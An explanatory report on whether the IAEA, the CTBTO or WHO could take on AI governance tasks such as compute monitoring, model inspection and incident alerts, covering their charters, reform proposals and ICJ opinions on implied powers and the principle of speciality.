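# Extending the mandates of the IAEA, CTBTO or WHO to cover AI

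## What do the IAEA, CTBTO and WHO do, and what AI tasks might they be given?

Extending an international organisation's mandate means enlarging the purposes and powers that its member states have given it. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would extend the mandates of bodies that already deal with catastrophic technical or biological risks, so that governments need not found a new agency. These bodies are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions; and the World Health Organization (WHO), whose many tasks include collecting and passing on warnings of epidemics. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) maps what international bodies might do about AI, but leaves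 open whether the institutions should be new or "evolutions of existing organizations".

### The three bodies

The IAEA began work in 1957 under its founding treaty, the Statute. Its purposes are to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military ends. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. A 35-seat Board of Governors holds day-to-day authority. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking geography into account. The Board appoints the Director General, subject to the Conference's approval.

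The IAEA's power over a state depends on what that state has already accepted. Its safeguards use declarations, accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, but only in the agency's own projects or in arrangements for which the parties have requested safeguards. Most states have made that request because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, obliges them to. If inspectors find a breach, the Director General takes their report to the Board, which calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off assistance, ask for the return of the agency's materials and recommend suspending the state's privileges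 as a member. Sanctions and force are left to the Security Council, and Wasil and colleagues describe the IAEA's role as supplying information.

The IAEA already carries out safeguards checks on a large scale. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. But this work depends on access, which the agency has lacked in Iran. In November 2026, Rey Maté's *El OIEA denuncia que lleva más de un año sin verificar* (2026) reported that the agency had gone more than a year without the access it needs to verify Iran's programme. Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) reports that the agency has been unable to establish the state of Iran's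 near-weapons-grade uranium since the American strikes of June 2025. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at the Security Council to let inspectors in.

Strictly speaking, the CTBTO does not exist yet, because the treaty that would create it has not entered into force. The treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. Negotiators failed to reach consensus on the text, with India the chief objector, and Australia's ambassador took it to the United Nations, which voted on it on 10 September 1996. The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Peace and Health Blog (2026) lists this condition among the perceived weaknesses of the draft, because people worried that it would endanger the treaty itself.

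After thirty years, nine of the 44 ratifications that the test ban treaty needs to enter into force are still missing, and any one of these nine states can block it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Support is wide elsewhere. A joint statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports 187 signatures, and Tonga's ratification brought the number of parties to 179.

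The body commonly called the CTBTO is therefore a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up on 19 November 1996. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that the means of checking compliance must be working on the day the treaty takes effect, so the signatories needed a body to build them beforehand. A state joins the Commission by signing the treaty. All signatories sit in its plenary, which makes the decisions, and a Provisional Technical Secretariat in Vienna does the work. The design includes 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, which together form the International Monitoring System, and a data centre to process what they record. The Commission spends about 80 per cent of its budget on verification.

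The Commission can compel very little. It places stations by agreement with the countries that host them, and a member that does not pay its dues can lose its vote. The treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected explosion, but only after it enters into force. The CTBTO notes that the Commission would then dissolve, and a permanent organisation with a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council and a Director-General would replace it.

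WHO is older than either and has a much broader mandate. Its constitution took effect on 7 April 1948 and made it a specialised agency of the United Nations, with the objective of "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". The World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, governs WHO. A smaller Executive Board prepares the Assembly's business, and a Director-General heads the secretariat.

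WHO mostly issues advice. The main exception is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on health events that may cross borders, which had 197 states parties at the end of 2025. A government must notify WHO of any event on its territory that might amount to an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a press report, it can ask the government to confirm it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first answer. After consulting the state and a committee of experts, the Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

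Countries have fewer duties beyond this point. The recommendations that follow a declaration are non-binding by definition. WHO may offer to help assess an outbreak on site, but it cannot send a team if the country refuses. It can instead share what it knows with other governments.

### Compute, training runs and frontier AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a *training run*, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process huge amounts of text, images or other data, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The result is a file that its owner can copy or send over a network like any other.

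*Compute* means both the chips and the number of calculations they perform. For ordinary text models, a common rule of thumb is that the number of calculations in a training run equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in a little over 17 days. Someone who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run there. Finished models run on the same kinds of chips, so a count of chips alone does not show what they were used for.

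*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more companies could afford to build it. A rule that applies above a fixed number of training operations would cover a different class of model each year.

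### Six tasks for an international body

Most of the work proposed for an international AI body falls under six functions. Ho and colleagues list all of them except incident alert, the function closest to WHO's daily work.

*Scientific assessment* means reviewing the evidence and giving governments a common account of what AI can do and what could go wrong. For example, an expert panel might report each year on whether the newest models could help a person with no training in chemistry make a nerve agent. Ho and colleagues count policy work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, as an early effort of this kind. They expect limited research and political pressure to make such assessments difficult.

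*Technical standards* are written rules for building, testing and securing AI systems. A standard could specify which tests for dangerous capabilities a developer runs before releasing a model, and how it reports the results. The IAEA sets comparable standards for radiation safety. They apply to its own operations and to those it assists, but to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. The private standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun work on AI standards by 2023, though Ho and colleagues found little support for putting standards into practice and little certification.

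Under *incident reporting and alert*, governments report AI incidents to the host body (the existing organisation that has taken on the AI function), which warns other countries at risk. For example, if a company discovered that thieves had copied the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software, its government would tell the host body within a day, and the host body would warn the countries whose power grids run the vulnerable programs.

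*Monitoring of compute* means tracking where large numbers of AI chips are and, if possible, what they are used for. States might declare every data centre above a certain size to a common register, and the host body would compare the declarations with chip makers' sales records. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of certain AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, but a register would count the chips that buyers have rather than restrict sales.

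*Inspection of facilities and models* goes further by sending people or instruments to look. Inspectors could visit a data centre, check its logs against the training run the owner had declared, and test whether the finished model will write malicious code. Inspecting the site and testing the model need different skills, because a data centre is a building with a heavy power supply that a satellite can photograph, while a model is a file that inspectors learn about by running it.

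*Assistance to states* covers training, equipment and access. A host body might train officials from a country that has no AI laboratory but must still regulate the AI products its citizens use, or help the country's health ministry obtain a suitable model. The IAEA has trained scientists and supplied nuclear know-how since it was founded, and Wasil and colleagues see the promise of such help as one reason states accept inspection.

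Ho and colleagues match these functions to different goals. Spreading the benefits of AI requires shared assessment and access, but not inspectors. Safe development requires standards, while monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips are marked only "maybe". For managing rivalry between states, monitoring and input controls are both marked "yes". Ho and colleagues also list joint safety research and the joint building of frontier models, for which they look to precedents outside the three bodies, such as the physics laboratory CERN.

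### Four ways a mandate can grow

An organisation can be given a new task in four ways, which differ in how many governments must agree and what the organisation can then demand. Incident reporting is a useful example because any of the four could lead to some version of it.

The least demanding way to extend a mandate is for the secretariat to interpret the existing text as covering the new activity. For example, the IAEA's Statute lets the agency foster the exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and its staff could treat a bulletin on faults in AI software at nuclear plants as part of that. States don't have to sign anything or submit reports.

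The next option is a decision by the governing body. At the IAEA, most questions need a simple majority of those voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. A resolution could create an AI incident desk, staff it and invite members to use it, but members could ignore the invitation. The IAEA Statute also lets the Board settle some definitions, such as which further substances count as fissionable material. Unusually, WHO's Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline. The IHR were adopted this way, and their latest amendments took effect through the same process in September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, had rejected those amendments.

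A separate protocol is harder to adopt because each state must join it individually, and it binds only those that do. But it can impose firm duties, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting a stolen AI model. The best-known case is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model text that gives the agency wider information and access in a state. States can decline to join it, and some do. A planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include the protocol, but Grossi found the deal's inspection provisions satisfactory, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026).

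The most demanding way to extend a mandate is to amend the organisation's charter, which could add AI to its purposes and require members to report. Governments have seldom done this. The French edition of the Statute on the IAEA's website lists amendments that took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, all to the article on the Board's composition. An amendment at the IAEA needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, though a member unwilling to accept the change may leave. The CTBTO's charter is the test-ban treaty, whose amendment procedure cannot be used until the treaty enters into force.

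## Who wants to use existing bodies, and who wants a new agency?

"IAEA for AI" has been a popular slogan since 2023, but it can refer to three plans. Governments could found a new AI agency modelled on the IAEA. They could start AI programmes inside existing agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for telecoms standards. Or they could give AI functions to the IAEA itself. A new agency has the most supporters, and AI programmes in existing agencies have some. Explicit proposals to give the IAEA, the CTBTO or WHO a general role in AI are very hard to find.

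### A new agency modelled on the IAEA

The best-known proposal comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI far more capable than people. Above some threshold of capability or compute, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The post uses the IAEA as an example and does not propose that the IAEA itself do the inspecting.

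Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argued for an international AI agency in August 2021, in an article cited in his *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later proposed an IAEA-like agency, as Afina and Lewis note in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) dates that proposal to mid-2023. In November 2026, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

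Belfield's own design, one of the more detailed, is an agency that would write safeguards standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. The institutes would start by evaluating new models and sharing the results, and governments would agree on risk thresholds at international summits. Monitors would then check what companies publish against the rules, and eventually auditors would visit data centres. Belfield is encouraged that the IAEA started modestly, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

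Critics of the IAEA analogy say that governments do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that model evaluations will provide evidence of the danger, that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of physical equipment, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. Opinion on the danger has shifted since Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call the risks "no longer speculative" and point to AI's growing cyber capabilities and to security flaws found in systems worldwide.

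Chesterman and his co-author Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, both worked on the UN's AI advisory body. They want an International AI Agency to maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments learn to regulate. It would not license every model. A coalition including states such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start without waiting for a universal treaty, though the agency would need the United States and China in the long run. They were partly answering Altman, who had proposed an authority with inspection powers in 2023 but on 2 July 2026 called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework". By their account, he now wanted a US-led forum and did not mention the UN.

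*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal, in which the two great powers would negotiate first, starting immediately, so that a UN-convened agency could exist by 2028. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy says in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that any such body is unlikely to appear because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

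### AI work inside existing agencies

Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues against a global AI agency and for separate initiatives within existing UN bodies. He reasons that AI poses different problems in different fields, and that a single agency with a vague mandate would probably handle them badly. Autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition is a human rights issue, and poor countries' access to AI is a development issue. He wants the UN to set up working groups to identify the problems it is well placed to deal with. The ITU would do more on technical standards, and other agencies would build up expertise on AI in their own fields. He expects voluntary frameworks to achieve more than binding rules, though he accepts that some problems may eventually need a new institution.

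He also thinks the IAEA is a poor template. Nuclear energy requires reactors, fissile material and often classified knowledge, whereas data, algorithms and AI expertise are easier to obtain. A handful of states dominate the nuclear sector, but companies, start-ups and universities drive much of AI, so an agency designed to check on governments and nuclear plants would miss many of those developing it.

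Afina and Lewis would accept either a new agency or an expanded International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They want either body to collect evidence for governments to use, as the UN's climate panel does. They like the ITU because its members regularly revise its radio rules at a world conference.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith originally proposed a new International Artificial Intelligence Organization, when governments had hardly begun to discuss regulating AI. They changed their minds in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020). By then the OECD had opened an AI policy observatory and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting standards on AI ethics. They thought adding another institution would be counterproductive if one of these could do the job. They saw the OECD's forum as flexible enough for early talks, with an established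 organisation behind it if governments later wanted something more formal, but it would need a way to represent countries outside the OECD.

The most modest plan appeared in PassBlue in July 2026. In *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, notes that British and American government institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He proposes a small, permanent evaluation unit, which the UN could set up under its UN80 reform programme using assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. The developers would extend their existing agreements with the British and American governments to this unit. Accascina cites the IAEA as proof that international staff can work inside a sensitive industry, but says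 the UN does not need a new agency to begin with.

However, the unit would have no right to see anything. Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories. He also describes how the White House used an export-control order to take Anthropic's most capable model offline and, two weeks later, allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. A government with that power could presumably also stop a company from showing a model to the UN.

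### The IAEA itself

When these authors propose an existing host for AI work, they name the ITU, the OECD, UNESCO or the Computing Centre. They often mention the IAEA, but as a model to imitate. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds the IAEA among the most discussed models. The review doesn't show how rare proposals to extend the agency are, because Hatz excluded works that would expand existing agreements to cover specific uses of AI, such as weapons.

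Ho and colleagues sketch four institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to frontier AI, and a joint safety research project. They leave open whether new or existing bodies should do this work. They cite the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency and an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering as precedents for the standards organisation. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is one of their precedents for the access partnership, but they do not recommend that the IAEA take on either job.

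Modeling a new agency on the IAEA also involves different trade-offs from extending the IAEA's own mandate. The founders of a new agency could borrow the IAEA's inspection methods and ignore its rules on uranium, but they would start without members, money or staff. The IAEA has all three, but its Statute is about atomic energy and governments designed its Board around nuclear technology.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call "AI governance", according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He said the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all that in one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common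 criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, just as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

According to the Russian headline, Grossi opposes global control of AI, but his quoted words don't go that far. He was not discussing the IAEA's mandate, and he was speaking as a candidate for UN Secretary-General as well as head of the agency. In RIA Novosti's *Гросси заявил, что при избрании генсеком ООН будет вести диалог со всеми* (2026), he promised to talk to everyone if elected, so he may have had reasons to avoid a proposal that great powers dislike. Another candidate was less cautious and called that September for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports.

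Grossi could not block an extension that the member states wanted. But he runs the secretariat, and without his support its staff would find it difficult to interpret the existing text more broadly, which is the least demanding way to extend the IAEA's mandate. His comparison with Rosatom also has a problem, because Rosatom belongs to an IAEA member state that has accepted obligations to the agency, whereas most leading AI companies are private and their governments have accepted no comparable obligations on AI.

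### Why governments usually adapt before they create

*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) offers a general explanation for why governments tend to treat a new organisation as a last resort. In its account, a government with an international problem can *use* the institution that already handles such matters, *select* another existing one, *change* an institution's rules, or *create* a new one. Each option is generally harder and more uncertain than the one before. Officials have too little time and information to compare every possible design, so they try the easier options first and stop when they find one that is good enough.

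Governments that wanted to warn each other about stolen AI models would first try the channels their cybersecurity agencies already use. If those proved inadequate, they might take the matter to a forum such as the ITU or the OECD. They would try to rewrite an organisation's mandate only if no forum was acceptable, and would found an agency only if that failed too. Giving the job to the IAEA would mean changing its mandate, since its Statute is about atomic energy. On this theory, extending a mandate is therefore easier than creating an agency, but governments would first turn to organisations that already work on AI and may need no new mandate.

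Canada and France made an early attempt to create an AI body in 2018, when they proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Cihon, Maas and Kemp report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that the G7 rejected the proposal in 2019 and that negotiations then moved to the OECD. The plan survived under another name, the Global Partnership on AI.

The theory explains what governments tend to do, which may not be what they should do. Officials can choose an arrangement that is good enough for them but bad at finding a secret training run.

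### The arguments for extending a mandate

The most obvious argument for using an existing organisation is speed, because it can put AI on the agenda of its next meeting, whereas a new treaty can take years. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months.

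Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, accepts that governments often turn to existing institutions when something unexpected happens, because this lets them react faster. But she suggests, without measuring it, that building a specialised institution from scratch might be quicker, cheaper and more effective overall than using up time and political goodwill on restructuring an old one. The history of the International Labour Organization provides some support for this. Cihon and colleagues note that the organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s.

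The CTBTO's history suggests that how quickly an organisation can start work depends less on its age than on what its members must agree to. Governments set up its Preparatory Commission within ten weeks of the UN vote on the nuclear test ban treaty, but the treaty is still not in force. A new AI office with no powers could also open quickly. Extending an existing body's mandate saves the most time where its governing body can act by an ordinary vote, and much less where states have to accept new duties one by one.

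Existing bodies also have trained staff. Cihon and colleagues worry that if many organisations work on AI, each will have to pay for the same scarce machine-learning specialists. But the staff of these three bodies trained for other work. Afina and Lewis point out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of nuclear materials, which have measurable signatures, but a copied model leaves no such traces.

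Belfield proposes monitoring the training run, which by 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. He admits his case weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, make such large facilities unnecessary. Even if he is right, the IAEA would have to compete with the companies it would inspect to hire people who understand chips and models. Belfield's plan draws on the AI safety institutes, which already have some of these people.

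Inspectors also need legal immunity, which gets less attention. The IAEA's Statute and WHO's constitution oblige members to grant the privileges and immunities that the organisation needs for its functions. These protect officials from lawsuits over their work and keep governments out of the organisation's files. A new agency would have to negotiate the same protection. But the existing immunities might not cover AI inspections, because a government could argue that an IAEA official in a data centre was not performing one of the agency's functions. Immunity also does not give inspectors a right of entry. It might even make companies less willing to admit them, since a developer whose model leaked through an inspector could have nobody to sue.

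Wide membership looks like a stronger argument for using an existing body. Belfield counts 178 of the 193 UN members in the IAEA, and a coalition of willing states would take years to match that. But those states joined a nuclear agency, and they would have to consent again before they had any obligations to it on AI. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

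Members would also bring old disputes with them, such as the IAEA's dispute with Iran or the resentment over states that have not ratified the test-ban treaty. AI itself also divides the UN's members. Nabil cites the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Although it was not binding, India, Russia and three other states voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained.

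The remaining argument is that the world already has too many institutions. Overlapping bodies can work against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. From 1987 it encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Having many institutions is also expensive for poor countries, which have to send delegates to every meeting.

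But extension reduces the crowding only if governments settle on one host. If the IAEA monitored compute and WHO handled incident alerts, AI governance would be split between organisations with different members, rules and budgets. With a single host, however, lobbyists need to win over only one organisation, and its failure affects every task. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic as a warning. They think a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork, but a bad one could be worse, partly because an ineffective institution can block a better one. The remedies they mention include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a mandate on a fixed date unless members renew it. The IAEA's Board or WHO's Assembly could put such a clause in the resolution that starts an AI programme.

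## How far can a treaty body's powers stretch without a new treaty?

A resolution of the IAEA's Board or WHO's Assembly can start an AI programme only if the organisation has the power to run one. None of the three charters mentions AI, but that alone does not rule out such a programme, because international organisations also have powers that their charters do not state. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has issued several advisory opinions on how far these unwritten powers extend. The opinions are not binding but carry great weight.

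### Powers that nobody wrote down

In 1948 attackers killed several people working for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter has no article on whether the UN can claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice. The Court answered yes in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), holding that the UN must have the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties", even where the Charter does not list them. Lawyers call these *implied powers*.

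The judges inferred the UN's power to bring claims from the work it had to do. The UN had to send staff to dangerous places. Its staff could not be independent if they had to rely on their own governments for protection, and the UN could not function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. The judges concluded that the UN had to be able to bring claims in its own name, both for its own losses and for those of the victims. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, accepted claims for the UN's own losses as a proper use of implied powers, but not claims for the victims' losses. He thought an implied power had to follow from one that the Charter expressly gave.

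Implied powers could therefore cover the details of an AI inspectorate's work, but they could not create the inspectorate. An agency with a charter mandate to inspect data centres could probably hire chip engineers and carry sealed instruments across borders without a separate article for each. Without that mandate, it could not infer a right to inspect from the danger of AI.

A later opinion took a broader view of an organisation's powers. The UN sent a force to Egypt in 1956 and another to the Congo in 1960. Some members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay some or all of their share of the costs. One argument for their position was that only the Security Council could act on peace and security. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) rejected that argument. The judges noted that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary"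 but not exclusive, and that the force in Egypt was there with the consent of the governments concerned. They held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the General Assembly could divide among all members.

The 1962 opinion also says that if the UN can plausibly claim an action was appropriate for one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires", meaning not beyond its powers. The judges pointed out that the UN has no procedure for striking down its own decisions. Governments drafting the Charter in 1945 rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on the Charter's meaning, so each UN organ has to judge its own jurisdiction, at least at first.

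This test is easier to pass than the one from 1949, because "appropriate" is weaker than "essential" and the objector has to overcome the presumption. But the IAEA's Board could not rely on this test alone to adopt an AI programme and leave objectors to prove that it lacked the power, because the IAEA, the CTBTO and WHO each have one subject, while the UN's purposes cover peace, economic cooperation and human rights. The opinion also did not settle who would pay, and France and the Soviet Union still refused to do so.

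### The question WHO could not ask

The Court applied a stricter rule in a WHO case that began with a campaign against nuclear weapons. In May 1992, 14 countries proposed that WHO seek an opinion on whether using such weapons was lawful. According to the *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda* (1996), which traces the debates through WHO's records, WHO's Legal Counsel advised that the question did not readily fit any of the organisation's 22 constitutional functions, and a committee kept it off that year's agenda.

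A year later 21 countries tried again. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a campaign group, spoke in favour and offered to help raise the money. The Legal Counsel repeated his advice, and the UN's legal office had written that the UN was better placed to deal with the matter. The United States asked the World Health Assembly to declare the question outside WHO's competence, but lost the secret ballot by 62 votes to 38, with 3 abstentions. On 14 May 1993 the Assembly adopted the request by 73 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions. Another 41 members were absent, so fewer than half of the 164 members had voted for it.

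The World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would, given the effects on health and the environment, breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. On 8 July 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for a UN specialised agency to get an opinion: the General Assembly must have authorised it to ask, the question must be a legal one, and the question must fall within the scope of the agency's activities. WHO's request met the first two conditions, even though the question was also political, but not the third.

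WHO failed on scope because the judges found that the lawfulness of a nuclear attack had too little to do with any of WHO's functions. They read Article 2 of its constitution, which lists those functions, as allowing WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity" and to take preventive measures to protect people's health. But a nuclear explosion causes the same burns and cancers whether or not the attacker broke the law, and WHO would have to plan for them and treat them in the same way.

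The judges then set out the *principle of speciality*. Unlike a state, which has general competence, an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, within limits set by their common purposes. It can also have implied powers, but the judges did not think WHO's purposes necessarily implied a power to deal with the legality of nuclear weapons. They also relied on the structure of the UN system, in which the UN itself has general powers and is responsible for arms control, while specialised agencies such as WHO handle particular sectors. They reasoned that the term "specialised" would mean very little if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon affected its objectives.

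WHO's supporters pointed to its 1987 report, which had concluded that the only way to treat the effects of nuclear war was to prevent it. The Court answered that WHO could take only those preventive actions that fell within its functions, and noted that the same report had left the political steps to others. The supporters also argued that the Assembly had adopted the request by the required majority. The Court held that following the voting rules does not make a decision valid if it goes beyond an organisation's powers. Established practice might have helped the supporters' case, because it can show how members understand their own treaty. But WHO's earlier resolutions dealt with health effects, and one resolution passed over opposition did not prove that the members agreed.

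The three dissenting judges thought the majority had misread the question. According to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, Judge Shahabuddeen took it to be about members' duties under WHO's own constitution, which he thought WHO could surely ask about. Judge Weeramantry objected to dividing UN agencies into rigid compartments. He argued that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work, and that WHO had as much right to ask about the legality of nuclear weapons as about the legality of a cancer-causing drug. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, described the expected casualties at length and wrote that placing such matters outside WHO's activities "borders on the unreal". He suspected that the majority had wanted to avoid a hard decision.

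If the Court wanted to avoid the subject of nuclear weapons, it soon had to address it, because the General Assembly had submitted its own question. The UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994) records a vote of 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions. The Court accepted that request on the day it refused WHO's, as Nonproarchive's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (2023) notes, so the judges could consider the subject, but not at WHO's request.

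WHO also kept its right to study the health effects of nuclear war. IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the World Health Assembly called for an updated study by 86 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. Legal power alone had not kept the work going. The earlier mandate had run out in 2020, according to IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025), and WHO had published nothing on the subject since 1993. In Health Policy Watch's *WHO gets mandate to update its work on health impacts*, a campaigner says that no NATO country voted for the new study.

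### From nuclear weapons to AI

Suppose a new AI model can guide an amateur through producing a dangerous virus. Under the International Court of Justice's 1996 reasoning, WHO could study that risk, prepare hospitals and advise governments on prevention. It could not ask the Court whether releasing the model was lawful, because the legality of the release would not change how the virus spread.

The analogy is weaker for technical standards. A rule requiring the model to refuse such requests, or its owner to keep the weights secure, could make an outbreak less likely. Such a rule is directly connected with health, unlike the legal status of a bomb, and Weeramantry's comparison with a dangerous drug fits it rather well. WHO would have a better case for writing standards on biological misuse than it had for asking its question in 1993.

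But the argument from the structure of the UN could defeat it. If governments treated the model as a weapon, then on the Court's view, regulating it would be a matter for the UN itself. The argument is weaker for civilian AI, which the Charter does not assign to any organisation. It also applies less directly to the IAEA and the CTBTO, which are not specialised agencies under the Charter, although the principle of speciality covers every international organisation.

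The case also concerned the WHO's right to ask the Court for advice, and the judges did not cancel any WHO programme. A secretariat could publish a study of AI without the Court's permission, and someone would have to challenge it before the Court could rule on it. Members' votes on such work matter legally as well as politically, because approving it without opposition for some years would build up the kind of practice that was missing in 1996. A divided vote, like the one of 73 to 40, would be little evidence of such practice.

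### What the IAEA's Statute covers

The IAEA's objective under Article II of its Statute is to enlarge "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and nearly every function in Article III also refers to atomic energy. Only Article III.A.5, which authorises the agency's safeguards, has a phrase that might reach further. It lets the IAEA apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", whereas a single state can request them only for its activities "in the field of atomic energy".

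Grammatically, the IAEA Statute's reference to atomic energy limits a state's own activities, not arrangements between states that the parties ask the agency to check. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs and asked the IAEA to check, their agreement would be a bilateral arrangement and the request would come from its parties. An enterprising lawyer could therefore argue that the Statute needs no change.

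This argument is weak, though. The rules of treaty interpretation that the Court applied in 1996 require reading words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and a cap on training runs does nothing for atomic energy. Safeguards under Article III.A.5 are also meant to keep materials, equipment and other help from the agency out of military use, whereas most proposed AI agreements are about accidents, misuse and loss of control. A safeguards text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) places the Article III.A.5 authority in the field of the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

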